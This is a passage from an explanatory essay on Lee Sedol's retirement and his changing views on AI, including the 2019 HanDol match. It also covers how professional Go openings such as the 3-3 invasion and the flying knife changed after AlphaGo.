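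AI was not the only reason he gave Yonhap. According to Gizmodo, he said that his dispute with the Korea Baduk Association over its use of membership fees had also influenced the decision, and he was suing to recover his own fees. Futurism adds that he felt he had nowhere left to play because he had left the Korean professional league over money and, as a South Korean, could not join the leagues in China or Japan. His nationality can't have barred him outright, since he had earned 120 million won in a Chinese league in 2016. Perhaps he meant that a Korean who had broken with his own association could not easily play abroad. Lists of his games show that he played much less in his final year, with 15 games in 2019 compared with 89 in 2018.

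CNN's report and the AFP version leave out the dispute. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019) names Vice, the Guardian and Business Insider among the outlets that reported AI as the reason for his retirement. Editors outside Korea understandably preferred a story about unbeatable AI to one about membership fees. The news was less surprising within the Go world. Power (2019), in *The Power Report*, a column for American players, wrote that Lee had hinted at retirement and had taken a long leave of absence before.

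### The farewell match against HanDol

In the same interview, Lee discussed a last match he had agreed to play in December against HanDol, a program made by the South Korean company NHN Entertainment. HanDol had learned without studying human games, and in January 2019 it had beaten five of the best players in Korea. Lee told Yonhap that he no longer followed Go news and expected to lose the first game even with a two-stone handicap.

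The organisers adjusted the handicap after each result. Kirby (2019) explained in the forum thread *Lee Sedol v HanDol* that Lee would have to play the second game without a handicap because he had won the first. Lee lost that game and got the two stones back.

| Game | Date | Place | Lee's handicap | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 December 2019 | Seoul | Two stones | Lee |
| 2 | 19 December 2019 | Seoul | None | HanDol |
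| 3 | 21 December 2019 | Sinan | Two stones | HanDol |

Lee played the first game defensively, which was unusual for him. The Korea Times (2019) reported that commentators saw HanDol make some strange mistakes and thought Lee's move 78 was critical. His famous move against AlphaGo was also move 78. "I should be happy but I feel a little bit empty," he said afterwards, adding that HanDol needed work before the next two games.

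The second game was the only one played without a handicap. A professional who reviewed it criticised Lee's play around moves 31 and 33. Before the third game, Lee said he cared less about winning than about playing in his own style.

Lee played the game in Sinan, the county that includes his home island, with his family watching. He had a two-stone handicap, but HanDol, as White, received 7.5 komi, which a player giving a handicap would not normally get. This offset roughly a third of the value of the two stones. HanDol played to kill Lee's stones in the first corner fight but missed a move that saved them. It slowly caught up, and the game was about even by move 100. Lee resigned after about 180 moves, according to a Yonhap report in The Korea Times.

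HanDol did not impress Lee much. According to Kirby's summary of an article about his comments, Lee found it hard to accept that the program was that strong at giving a handicap, and he thought one of his younger colleagues could probably have won the third game. It also seemed weaker to him than some Chinese programs. When he told Yonhap that AI "cannot be defeated", he meant in even games, like the one he lost to HanDol.

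He also thanked his family and the friends he had made through Go. He said that if he were born again, he would play the game but could not promise to become a professional. HanCinema's *Go Champion Lee Se-dol Loses 2:1 Against Korean AI* describes him fighting back tears as he said that "the old days were all meaningful and happy times". His 71-year-old mother had come from her island by ferry and bus to bring him flowers.

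### What Lee has said since

Lee appeared on several Korean television programmes in the months that followed. A forum user who watched one long talk show wrote in the thread *Lee Sedol retires from the KBA* that Lee linked his retirement "a bit" to the strength of AI, and that Lee regretted being complacent in 2016 and not listening to people who warned him about AlphaGo.

Lee described his mood in 2016 rather differently on the SBS programme *Master in the House* on 8 March 2020. Kang, in *'Master in the House' Lee Sedol Confesses*, reports him saying that he lost his confidence the day before the first game, while listening to the head of the company that had made AlphaGo. Both accounts could be true if he prepared too little because he was complacent and then became afraid at the last moment. But after the first game he had told reporters that he never imagined he would lose. His memory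 of the match had evidently shifted over four years, so his later explanations of the retirement should also be read with some caution.

Lee made the clearest of his early statements on 17 June 2020, on the tvN programme *You Quiz on the Block*. "AlphaGo influenced my decision to retire," he said, according to Kim's *Lee Sedol*. He had learned Go as a kind of art and scholarship, and AI had made him wonder whether it was as valuable as he had thought. He was firmer than he had been in Sinan, and said that if he could go back he would not become a professional.

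In July 2024 he put it more strongly, telling The New York Times that he had retired because he could no longer enjoy the game and that losing to AI had in a sense meant the collapse of his entire world, as Asia Economy's *Lee Sedol* reported. Yeon (2026), *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*, an interview from 31 August 2026 with the South Korean newspaper Financial News, contains his fullest explanation. He said he had hoped to advance the technique of Go and show others the way, but could not once he had to follow AI and try to understand it. With a laugh, he called himself the first person to lose a job to AI.

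Lee has given AI a larger role in his explanation over the years. In March 2019 he talked about age and Ke Jie, in November 2019 about AI and the fees, in 2020 about AlphaGo as an influence, and in interviews in 2024 and 2026 about AI as the cause. He may have come to understand his motives better with time. But he also had an audience that wanted to hear about AI. The 2026 interview was publicity for an AI conference where he was about to speak. Of his statements after retiring, the Yonhap interview probably deserves the most weight, because he gave it within a week of resigning and his reasons made a less tidy story.

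The evidence suggests that AI played a smaller part in Lee's retirement than the headlines claimed. Lee has consistently named AI as a reason since he retired, and there are no good grounds to doubt him. But his defeat in March 2016 did not end his career by itself, since he played more than a hundred further games at nearly his old level. He might well have retired around 2019 even without AlphaGo, given his age, his lawsuit and his record against Ke.

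AI may have mattered most in keeping him from coming back. In 2010 he returned from his first retirement and had his best year, and in 2014 a great match against Gu Li made him forget his second. Both times he could still hope to be the best player there was, but he could not in 2019, when AI was stronger than any human.

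## What does Lee Sedol say was lost, and has that view changed?

Lee has described what he lost to AI in much the same way since 2020. He learned Go as an art in which a professional's job was to find new ideas, and he thinks that job lost its point once a program could supply the answers. He has been more hopeful about AI outside Go, and in September 2026 he said that players had started to play in a human way again. But he made several of his most hopeful remarks at events run by companies that sell AI, which may have influenced what he said.

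### An art with an answer key

Part of what Lee missed had begun to disappear before AlphaGo. On *You Quiz on the Block* in June 2020, he also regretted how easily players could learn from other people's games online. "It wasn't like that when I first learned Go," he said, according to Kim. The English translation is muddled, but he seems to mean that professionals once had to work things out for themselves.

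The longer statements begin in March 2024, when Lee helped Google Korea celebrate its 20th anniversary. Google, which owns DeepMind, published an essay by him on its blog that month. In *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), he wrote that AlphaGo had to be "creative, not just calculative" and that students could learn far more by studying games played by AI. He was "quite optimistic" about the technology if people set clear principles for it. He did not mention retiring, and Google's introduction still called him a professional player, although he had retired more than four years earlier.

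Four months later he was much gloomier. "People used to be in awe of creativity, originality and innovation," he told The New York Times, and he thought much of that awe had disappeared since AI came. *Defeated by Artificial Intelligence, a legend in the board game Go warns* (Wakabayashi and Jin, 2024) explains that Lee had regarded Go as an art form in which players expressed their personality and style. He also said it felt odd to play AlphaGo without trying to work out what his opponent was thinking and feeling. Go as he describes it seems to take two people responding to each other, whereas a program recommends the same move whoever the opponent is.

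Lee made the argument more sharply in his memoir, *Counting the Stones of Life*, published in Korean in August 2025. The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* translates a passage in which he describes Go as a game where each player searches for the best way forward. After AlphaGo, he writes, it became "a game with a predetermined answer", and he asks what purpose a professional serves in such a game. He considers comparing Go professionals to professional video gamers but decides that this flatters the Go professionals, since even video gamers don't simply copy a computer. The bookseller's blurb in Librairie Coréenne's *Lee Sedol, Reading the Numbers of Life* (2025) advertises Go and life as "A World Without Correct Answers", which is nearly the opposite of what he wrote about Go.

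Lee also writes in the memoir that he won game 4 with a move he would not have played against a person, because he meant it to make the program miscalculate. He felt he had cheated, so he played game 5 without such tricks and lost. He had been delighted with the win at the time, and may have reinterpreted the game in the nine years since. Still, a player who cared only about results would have no reason to be embarrassed by that move, so his embarrassment makes his talk of art more believable.

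In February 2026, Lee told MIT Technology Review that Go had become "a mind sport" and that players had "sought something greater" before AI. He said a game copied from an answer key is no longer art. The quotations appear in *Article* (Matovic, 2026), a discussion on a computer chess forum. He made almost the same comparison that August in his interview with Financial News, telling Yeon that art has no right answer and shouldn't have one, but that players now study with what amounts to an answer sheet. He said his work had lost its meaning because he had no new directions left to show.

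Almost all of this reached English readers in translation, so the exact words deserve less weight than the ideas. Lee expressed the same idea in a book, an American magazine and a Korean newspaper within about a year, so it is unlikely to be a translation error.

### Being the best

Lee combines several complaints that are easier to judge separately. The first, which he made to Yonhap in 2019, is that even the number one player would not be at the top.

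A stronger program does not by itself make the human title worthless. Sprinters still train for years to win an Olympic medal, even though a motorcycle is faster than any of them. Lee's conclusion depends on the further assumption that being the best human player is worth the effort only if nothing else plays better.

His own early career fits poorly with that assumption, because playing an opponent who seemed impossibly far above him made him want to play. In the 2020 television interview he called Lee Chang-ho "truly the AlphaGo of that time" and "practically a god of Go", and said he had probably never surpassed him completely. In 2001 he won the first two games of a final against Lee Chang-ho, lost the next three and cried bitterly. When he beat Lee Chang-ho two years later, he laughed harder than he ever had over Go.

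Unlike Lee Chang-ho, who could lose, programs were already out of reach by 2019 and still improving, so Lee Sedol could not hope to catch up however hard he worked. For someone who had always aimed to be first, this was a serious loss. The argument is weaker for the profession in general, because most professionals never had a realistic chance of becoming the world's best player and presumably had other reasons for thinking their careers worthwhile.

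### Originality

Lee's claim about originality depends on players' access to strong programs as well as the programs' strength. If DeepMind had withheld AlphaGo after the match and nobody had built a similar program, players would have known that a stronger player existed but would have had no answers to copy. Those answers became available when people could run such programs themselves, beginning with Leela Zero, a free program whose development started in 2017.

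Go has always had right answers. It is a finite game with no chance or hidden information, so every position has a best possible result, whether or not anyone knows it. Programs only estimate that result, and stronger programs improve on the estimates of weaker ones, as when KataGo finds better moves than AlphaGo's. "A predetermined answer" is therefore an exaggeration of what programs provide.

Players can now use a program to settle questions that used to be matters of opinion, and in seconds it gives a more reliable evaluation than any professional could. Few colleagues will give a player's new idea the benefit of the doubt if the program rates it poorly, and when the program rates an idea highly, it would often have suggested the move anyway. Lee is probably right that a player who wants to discover things before anyone else has much less room to do so than in 2015.

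He may be too quick to conclude that nothing worthwhile is left, however, because programs give their answers without reasons. In July 2026 he told business leaders that he was amazed by AlphaGo Master, a later version that beat the world's best players in 2017. He was not amazed by AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, because he could not understand what its moves were meant to achieve (Jo, 2026, *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo*). Working out why such moves succeed, and explaining it in terms other players can use, would be a real contribution to the game, though Lee does not seem to count it as one. A professional who enjoys explaining things could reasonably disagree with him about which kinds of work are worth a lifetime.

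Players can also copy programs only up to a point. They can't use one during a serious game, and an opponent can at any move leave the sequences they have studied. After that, they must judge and calculate for themselves. Lee's remark about the answer key fits preparation and the early opening much better than it fits a fight in the middle of the board on move 120.

His statement to The New York Times is broader, since it concerns what people admire rather than what professionals do, but the evidence is against it. The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026) reports that Hassabis was still calling move 37 the "most incredible moment" of the match in April 2026, because it demonstrated that AI could be creative. Lee himself had praised AlphaGo's creativity in his essay for Google. People evidently still admire originality, but they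 have stopped assuming that it has to come from a person, which may be harder for a man famous for his originality to accept.

### Enjoyment

"I could no longer enjoy the game," Lee said in the same 2024 interview. He knows best whether he enjoyed it, but a stronger program can't be enough to spoil Go for people in general, because nearly everyone who plays has always known that other people were far better. Lee's brother Sang-hoon, who was shocked by the result in 2016, still plays professionally and trains with AI.

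In The Asia Business Daily's English translation of its Korean report on the interview, the sentence became "I could no longer enjoy playing matches" (Kim's version). The earlier wording suggests that he had lost interest in Go altogether, while this one suggests that he was tired of competing. Both are consistent with his retirement from tournaments, but only the second fits easily with what he did next.

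Lee kept playing against programs after he retired. In March 2026 he said that he had lost to AI even with a two-stone handicap. Kim Hyun-dong reports in *Can't stop AI in Go* that Lee then barely won a match in which the program had 20 seconds and he had unlimited time. Lee also said that he had never played AI without a handicap since retiring, but he must have been leaving out the even game he lost to HanDol in his farewell match. He seems to be still curious about Go, since he bargained over time limits to get a game he could win.

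The artist Trevor Paglen asked a more general version of the question at a forum in Seoul on 17 November 2026. He wondered what would happen to the joy of figuring things out once AI could solve problems that take people years (Park, 2026, *If AI can find the answers, what's left for us*). Most Go players would probably lose little of that joy, since beginners have long enjoyed solving problems that their teachers had already solved. Lee wanted to work out what nobody knew yet, and a program can spoil that pleasure much more easily.

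### Kinder words about AI

On 9 March 2026, ten years to the day after his first game with AlphaGo, Lee returned to the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul for a product demonstration. Enhans, a Korean company that makes AI agents for businesses, hosted the event, and Anthropic, NVIDIA and Microsoft sponsored it. Lee told the agents what sort of Go program he wanted, and they built it in about 20 minutes. After exchanging a few moves with it, he said it felt stronger than AlphaGo and that a human probably couldn't beat it.

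He also said that people had moved from competing against AI to collaborating with it, and that AI could make Go easier to learn. In Enhans' press release *10 Years After AlphaGo, Lee Sedol Returns* (2026), he calls AI a tool that lets people "unlock greater creativity". MIT Technology Review had published his remark about the answer key only ten days earlier.

Google Korea brought Lee and Hassabis together in Seoul on 29 April for another anniversary event. Lee called the 2016 match an incredible stroke of luck. He said he had taken pride in playing creative Go, but AlphaGo "made me realize how limited my perspective was". These remarks come from Kim's report, which The Asia Business Daily translated with the help of AI.

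Lee's remark that he had been less creative than he believed is probably sincere, even though he made it as a guest at a Google event. In his memoir, where he had no host to please, he also grants that AlphaGo found moves that convention would have kept human players from considering. But admitting his own limits is different from saying, as he did to The New York Times, that creativity had lost its value.

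Lee was optimistic about AI in March 2024, mournful in July, mournful again in February 2026 and enthusiastic the next month, so it is hard to argue that he gradually came to accept it. He tends to talk about partnership when a technology company is the host and about loss when a journalist asks him about Go. He can believe both, since a person can find AI useful and still regret what it did to his profession.

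Lee sometimes tells business audiences things they would rather not hear. In a July 2026 lecture to company heads at a Federation of Korean Industries forum on the island of Jeju, he predicted that AI would create a "gap society" divided between those who used it well and everyone else. He said he had expected programs to bring Go players closer together but believed the opposite had happened.

Lee softened his view of Go itself most clearly on 9 September 2026, at a conference that Financial News organised with South Korea's science ministry. Jang (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, quotes Lee as saying that players had studied AI for years, had come to understand it much better, and had started again to play a kind of Go that belongs to humans. Lee estimated that a player who understands about three in ten of the moves a program suggests can reach the top ranks. To explain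 Lee's view, Jang adds that the programs' new patterns have become a foundation for original play.

Nine days earlier, the same newspaper had published his statement that a professional's work had lost its meaning. The two statements are compatible if the September remark is about younger players. Lee said at the conference that he and Shin Jin-seo, the Korean widely considered the best player today, were as far apart as heaven and earth, and that he would now need a handicap to play Shin. He put this down to the progress of AI. So he may think that originality is possible again for people who grew up with the programs, though it came too late for him. He offered no games as evidence, and the theme of the conversation was coexistence with AI, which encouraged a hopeful answer.

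### Advice and a new career

Lee's advice has changed less than his mood. He urges people to learn about AI before it reaches their work, because he ignored it until it beat him. "It may not be a happy ending," he told parents and students at an education fair in Seoul in 2024. He and his daughter, who was then 17 and choosing what to study, often talked about jobs that would be hard to replace with AI. Asked in September 2026 what he would tell himself ten years earlier, he said to prepare.

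He also tells people to be themselves. In February 2025 he gave a lecture to 498 new university students. The Asia Business Daily's *UNIST Special Professor Lee Sedol Holds 'Freshman OT Special Lecture'* (2025) sums up part of his message as "Individuality Is Your Competitive Edge". In Jeju he said that only humans have conviction, philosophy and narrative. In August 2026 he advised readers of Financial News to build their own knowledge before relying on a tool.

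This is odd advice from someone who believes that AI took the value out of individual style in Go. *대결에서 협력으로” 이세돌이 AI와 승부 아닌 '대화' 나눈 이유* (Park Eun-hae, 2026), which is marked as an advertisement for Enhans, contains a possible explanation. Lee says that AI is overwhelming in fields with clear rules, such as Go, but that humans have areas it cannot imitate. If so, Go would be a poor guide to other work. But he also told Yeon that it was too early to say where AI's limits lie, and he had been wrong about those limits before.

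He left professional Go without a plan. Since then he has written several books, designed board games, appeared in the Netflix competition *The Devil's Plan* and founded a Go academy for children with about a dozen branches. He has said that he would not become a professional again, but he teaches the game to children, so he evidently still thinks it is worth learning. The Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) made him a special professor in February 2025. According to UNIST (2025), he was to teach a year-long course on designing board games with Kang Soo Lee, a mechanical engineer.

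His latest job is a five-part reality series for the public broadcaster KBS, titled *Unemployed Lee Se-dol* in English, which began on 23 October 2026. In it he tries work that machines can't yet do, such as washing the windows of tall buildings and delivering yogurt drinks (Lee Yoon-seo, *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo*, 2026). The producer said the anniversary of the AlphaGo match helped inspire the programme. At the press conference the day before it started, Lee Sedol said the work had left his back stiff and that he was still "looking for something to replace Go" (The Korea Daily, *Lee Sedol — 43-Year-Old 'Unemployed' Go Legend Hands Out Business Cards*, 2026).

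Lee doesn't regret playing the match. He told Yeon that he would of course play AlphaGo again, that it was an honour to have been the first to face it in such a contest, and that his only regret was preparing so badly.

### The example of chess

Many people would answer Lee by pointing to chess. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* notes that his defeat drew comparisons with Kasparov's against Deep Blue. The public still follows the human world chess championship, although nobody believes the champion could beat a good program. Professional Go has kept its tournaments too. Spectators want to see what people can do under pressure, against the clock and an opponent who may also be nervous.

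This is a good answer to the complaint about rank, because the best human player can still win titles, money and admiration. It also shows that many people keep enjoying a game after computers have overtaken them. Lee might reply that he had all those things in 2016 and they weren't enough, but that reply would be more about him than about the game.

The example of chess is much less helpful on the question of originality, because Lee already accepts that the contests survived. When he says that Go has become a mind sport, he means that the competition remains but the art has gone. To change his mind, he would need to see players finding ideas of their own that hold up when a program checks them, not just more tournaments.

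Shin Jin-seo thinks players should try to find moves that go beyond a program's calculations. In a passage from his autobiography quoted in Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*, he calls such a move a *myosu*, or brilliant move, whereas a program's top recommendation is merely the correct move. He describes the goal as "an answer beyond the answer". If Shin or anyone else can find such moves even occasionally, Lee gave up on originality too soon.

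## Which opening moves did professionals change, and why?

Professionals changed their corner play more than any other part of the opening. They began to invade at the 3-3 point within the first ten or twenty moves, attach stones to positions they had once approached from a distance, and leave corner sequences half finished. In *PGD* (2022), a dataset of 98,043 professional games, players' agreement with KataGo's preferred moves rises sharply after 2016, mostly in the first 50 moves. Some of these changes came directly from AlphaGo's games. Others had begun years earlier, and professionals soon dropped several moves they had copied from the programs.

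### How the programs' moves reached players

For most of 2016, players had little to copy except AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. On 29 December, an account called Magister began beating professionals on Tygem, a Korean Go server. It changed its name to Master the next day and moved to a Chinese server, FoxGo, on 1 January 2017. It played about ten games a day with hardly a break, which made many people suspect it was a program. Gu Li, a co-founder of FoxGo, offered 100,000 yuan to the first person to beat it.

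By 4 January Master had won all 60 games, and nobody had collected the money. Three of the wins were against Ke Jie and five against Park Jung-hwan. After the 59th win, a message in the chat room identified the operator as Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul. Most of the games allowed only 20 or 30 seconds a move, which favours a computer, but in May 2017 the same version beat Ke 3–0 in long games at a summit in Wuzhen, China.

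DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition and said in Google's *AlphaGo’s next move*, its statement at the end of the summit, that it would turn to scientific problems. It also published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Fan Hui wrote commentaries for DeepMind's *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* and consulted leading Chinese professionals. When he asked Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang about one early exchange, they said it was unusual but lost nothing.

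On 11 December 2017, DeepMind released an online teaching tool that gave AlphaGo Master's win rates for about 6,000 openings drawn from 230,000 human games. Game records showed only the moves AlphaGo had played, but the tool also let players look up moves it would never have chosen, as long as DeepMind had included the position. Amateurs were soon comparing their favourite discoveries in the forum thread *Let's study AlphaGo's opening book*.

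Free programs removed that limit. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) dates their arrival to October 2017, when work on Leela Zero began. Leela Zero started from random play and needed months of training to overtake professionals, so players could not study with a superhuman program at home until a little later.

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu first released in 2019, added an estimate of the score. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told the game designer Frank Lantz in August 2026 that the estimate made KataGo more useful for study than any earlier program, because people judge a game by counting points. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo's training, lists large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as known blind spots of the strongest programs, including KataGo.

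### The 3-3 invasion, move by move

In the usual notation, the letters A to T (without I) number the columns from left to right, and the rows run from 1 at the bottom to 19 at the top. White has a stone at D4, the 4-4 point of the lower left corner, and there is nothing else nearby. The old joseki went like this:

1. Black invades at C3, the 3-3 point. White blocks at D3, which stops Black from spreading along the bottom.
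2. Black pushes up to C4. White bends round the end of Black's stones at C5, a move that players call a hane.
3. Black plays a hane of its own at B5, and White extends to C6.
4. Black connects at B4, where White could have cut. White has a cutting point of its own at D5 and guards it with a stone at D6.
5. Black plays another hane at D2, underneath White's stone at D3, and White blocks at E2.
6. Black connects at C2. White guards the cutting point at E3 with a stone at F3.

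Black now has a living corner of roughly eight points and the initiative. White's seven outside stones stop Black from getting out to either side or into the centre.

Teachers considered this a bad trade early in the game because a wall is worth most when the board is empty. White can use it to build territory on two sides and to attack any black stone that comes near, while Black's eight points will never grow. Lin (2017) wrote in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, an article for the European Go Federation, that professionals used the invasion only when neither of the ordinary approaches to the corner was good, for instance when White already had stones along both sides.

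Professionals did sometimes invade fairly early before AlphaGo. In *Low Chinese*, the forum user moyoaji complained in February 2014 that professionals had been invading at the 3-3 point against the low Chinese opening for about a year. But nobody invaded a corner where the 4-4 stone stood alone.

AlphaGo Master did that at move 19 of its 23rd online game, on 31 December 2016, and again at move 29 of the 36th. Lin names Kim Jiseok as its opponent in the 23rd game, but lists of the 60 games give another Korean, Kim Jung-hyun.

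AlphaGo stopped after step 4, leaving out the last two exchanges, D2 for E2 and C2 for F3 (Baker and Fan, *Innovations of AlphaGo*, DeepMind website, April 2017). Players had always made these exchanges automatically because White has to answer both and they make Black's corner completely safe.

But the corner doesn't need them. If White plays first on the lower side, Black can still live there or escape up the left. That attack wouldn't kill the group, so Black doesn't have to defend against it, and both players do better to play elsewhere.

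White gains much more from the exchanges than Black does. The stones at E2 and F3 make the wall solid along the bottom, where Black would later like to reduce White's territory. They also help at the other cutting point, where D6 protects D5 only indirectly and Black can threaten to cut by playing E5. With E2 and F3 on the board, White's lower stones are strong enough on their own that White may ignore the threat. Without them, the cut would leave D3 and D4 weak. According to resigning in sente's *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021), an article on a Go strategy blog, this was the main correction that the programs made to the old theory.

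Black has the initiative after both the old version and AlphaGo's, because White makes the last move in each, though people often credit AlphaGo's version for it. The difference is that in AlphaGo's version, Black doesn't strengthen White's wall before using the initiative.

AlphaGo plays for influence in some games, and gives it away when it has a way to neutralise it. Baker and Fan show an example of each. In one game, AlphaGo lets its opponent have three corners and wins with influence across the whole board. In the other, the 24th online game, it crawls along the second line for six stones and gets only four points of territory, although Go players have a saying that on the second line there is only defeat. In exchange, the stones keep two white groups apart, and AlphaGo later wears down White's influence from above and below.

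### How professionals took it up

By 10 April 2017, Baker and Fan knew of one professional who had tried the invasion in an official game. Others followed quickly. Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, says in their article that after AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore".

In the first experiments, players invaded to take the corner and then use the initiative to limit the wall. Yu Zhiying, a 5 dan, and Park Yeonghun, a 9 dan, played a game of this kind on 27 March. The Chinese 6 dan Li Zhe argued, more ambitiously, that the invasion takes away the 4-4 stone's base, the room along the edge where it could make a living group, and that an ordinary approach move puts too little pressure on the stone. On this view, the wall is a group without eyes that Black can attack.

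Li demonstrated this on 27 April against Li Xuanhao. He invaded at move 7, and at move 15 he placed a stone on the side in front of White's wall. Lin writes that ten moves later it was hard to tell which side was attacking. AlphaGo could not explain its moves, so professionals had to explain them themselves, and Li's explanation changed how others used this move.

Ke Jie adopted the invasion faster than anyone. In the forum thread *The Reign of Ke Jie*, Uberdude, a strong British amateur, joked around 5 May that Ke was invading earlier with each round of the Chinese league. On 16 May, against Li Qincheng, Ke invaded at move 6. He won game after game until he lost to Tan Xiao, in a game where he had not invaded. His streak is weak evidence for the move, since most people already thought he was the best player in the world. Lin points out that Ke and Li Qincheng both misjudged the timing of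 an exchange in their game because the shape was so new to them.

By 2019 the 3-3 invasion was routine. *The Twenty Most Popular Current (2019) Joseki* (2019), a forum user's count of corner sequences in professional games from 1 January to 21 November of that year, lists 3-3 invasions in the top four places. They appeared about once in every three, four, ten and eleven games respectively. A game can contain more than one of them, so these rates can't be added to find the share of games with an invasion. In a later count of 5,916 professional games, the top two sequences were again invasions, at 26 and 20 percent. Neither count includes games from before 2016, but if Lin is right that players would have ridiculed an early invasion of a bare corner, the earlier figure must have been close to zero.

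### How the defender's reply changed

AlphaGo's first version also fell out of fashion. It leaves White with a weaker wall than before and Black to move, and players with White looked for something better. According to resigning in sente, White's extension to C6 in step 3 has largely disappeared from high-level openings. The table compares that extension with the simpler replies that replaced it, starting from the position after Black's push to C4.

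| White's plan | Corner | Outside | Who plays next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hane at C5, then extend to C6 | Black | White has a wall with weak points | Black |
| Hane at C5, then a second hane at B6 | White | Black captures a stone and gets a strong shape on the left | Black |
| Extend to D5, Black makes a knight's move along the edge | Black | White has a wall | White |
| Extend to D5, Black pushes to C5 | Black | White has a wall | White, if White wishes |

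White therefore chooses between keeping the corner and getting the next move. Resigning in sente's *The 3-3 Invasion 2-1* (2021) describes the second plan, the double hane, as the least complicated because neither side has much room to deviate. In the two lines that begin with D5, the invader takes the corner but gives up the initiative, which was the invasion's main attraction in early 2017.

Some professionals tried ignoring the invasion and playing elsewhere (*tenuki*). Lin mentions the experiment in May 2017 and comments only "Why not?" In *Tenuki after 3-3 invasion?*, a 2018 forum discussion of a Japanese television game, posters estimated that playing elsewhere lowered the win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points. One of them thought a 10-point loss might make little difference between human players. Another replied that professionals' results were also worse after tenuki, though the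 difference was less clear than in the programs' evaluations, but nobody in the thread gives numbers for those results.

### The flying knife

One reply to the invasion leads to much longer sequences. After Black's push to C4, White can play a knight's move from D4 to C6 instead of the hane at C5. A poster in the forum thread *Imitating AlphaGo* noticed that AlphaGo usually did this in its games against itself, whereas human players had usually chosen the hane. If Black pushes at C5, White can block at D5, returning to the last line of the table. If Black attaches underneath at B6, the result is the joseki known as the flying knife.

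The flying knife can fill the whole corner and much of the sides around it. Both players have stones that the other has cut off, so one wrong move can lose an entire group, and neither can easily stop once the fight has started. A professional with a few minutes left can't work all this out at the board, so a player who has learned the program's answers at home has a large advantage over one who is working them out for the first time.

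Professionals still took up the flying knife. By October 2018, its opening moves had appeared in more than 350 recent professional games, according to *Popular long 3-3 invasion joseki* (2018). In the 2019 count it appeared in about one game in 19. In the view of Resigning in sente, it offers only tiny advantages over the simpler lines, and either player can avoid it. Professionals presumably play it because opponents make mistakes. Morse told Lantz that people still fall into its traps after years of study, even in competitive games. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo used it against KataGo.

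Morse doesn't think it is typical of openings since AlphaGo. He believes professionals now memorise fewer long sequences than they did when anyone who wanted to play the Large Avalanche, an older joseki with many branches, had to know all of it. He thinks only a couple of joseki still force a player to answer move after move. But he took up Go after the match in Seoul, so he knows the earlier period only second-hand.

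### Large frameworks and the attachment at the 4-4 point

In the low Chinese opening, Black plays the 4-4 point at Q16, the 3-4 point at Q3 in the adjacent corner, and a third stone between them at R9. The three stones outline a framework along the right side. White used to enter it by approaching Q3 from a distance, but R9 leaves the approaching stone little room, so Black could attack it while building territory.

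The Chinese opening at first became more popular because of AlphaGo. The version that played Lee Sedol tended to play it, and professionals returned to it in 2016, according to gennan, a Dutch amateur writing in the 2021 forum thread *Did you stop playing Chinese style openings?* The opening declined after Master popularised a different arrangement in 2017, in which Black takes a 3-4 point and encloses that corner before building anything on the side.

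Shibano Toramaru, a leading Japanese professional, opens his discussion of the decline in his book *Fuseki Revolution* by asking what happened to the Chinese opening. According to a poster in kvasir's thread, who summarised his answer with the help of machine translation, White now attaches a stone directly on top of Q3, at Q4, instead of approaching it from a distance. Black can respond in several ways, but in each of them White settles quickly and the black stone at R9 ends up inefficiently placed. Cho Hyeyeon, a Korean 9 dan, also said in an August 2021 video that the Chinese opening had lost popularity because of this attachment.

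Michael Redmond, who commentated on the Seoul match, says professionals had studied and used the attachment long before AlphaGo. He suggests that it failed to catch on because of a traditional test in which players rearrange the order of moves to see whether any stone looks wasted. In the corner alone, the exchange looked bad for White. Programs evaluated the move as part of the whole board, which gave professionals who already half believed in it a reason to trust it.

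The game records are less clear than the testimony. Kvasir searched a public database and found only 65 games with the attachment, which was played late in most of them. Another poster, who reviews professional games with a program, says it often recommends waiting until the middle game to play the attachment. This may not mean much, because players stop using an opening once everyone considers it refuted, and then the refutation stops appearing too. Published records also come mostly from the later rounds of tournaments, so an opening that failed in the qualifiers would rarely appear in them.

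AlphaGo doesn't seem to have given up on the Chinese opening. Commenting on one of its self-play games, Fan Hui remarks that AlphaGo again shows its preference for the opening. Some professionals kept playing it too. Yamashita Keigo used a Chinese-style formation in a Japanese league game in 2021 and lost, although neither player played near the framework until about move 90. Two professionals say the opening declined, but "refuted" would be too strong.

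The other famous framework, three black stones on the 4-4 points and the midpoint of one side, began to lose favor before the programs. Takemiya Masaki popularized it in the 1970s and 1980s, and Shibano notes that even Takemiya no longer plays it. But in *Why no san-san and 3-5 in pro games?*, a forum thread from before the programs, an amateur already described it as an experiment that had not worked out very well. The early 3-3 invasion must have hurt it further, since both of its corners are open to one.

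In *More Shibano AI magic* (2020), John Fairbairn wrote that AI had made certain opening plays disappear "almost overnight." Before computers, a few people had enough authority to have the same effect. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes a white move at K16 that was growing in popularity in the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the century, called it poor, and it soon vanished from professional play.

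### Enclosures and shoulder hits

An enclosure is a pair of stones that guards a corner. Players used to keep their distance from one because they believed that touching a strong position makes it stronger. The argument for attaching a White stone to Black's enclosure is that Black's replies add stones to a corner that was already safe, while White gets a foothold or a useful forcing move outside it. Shibano uses the same reasoning to argue against R9.

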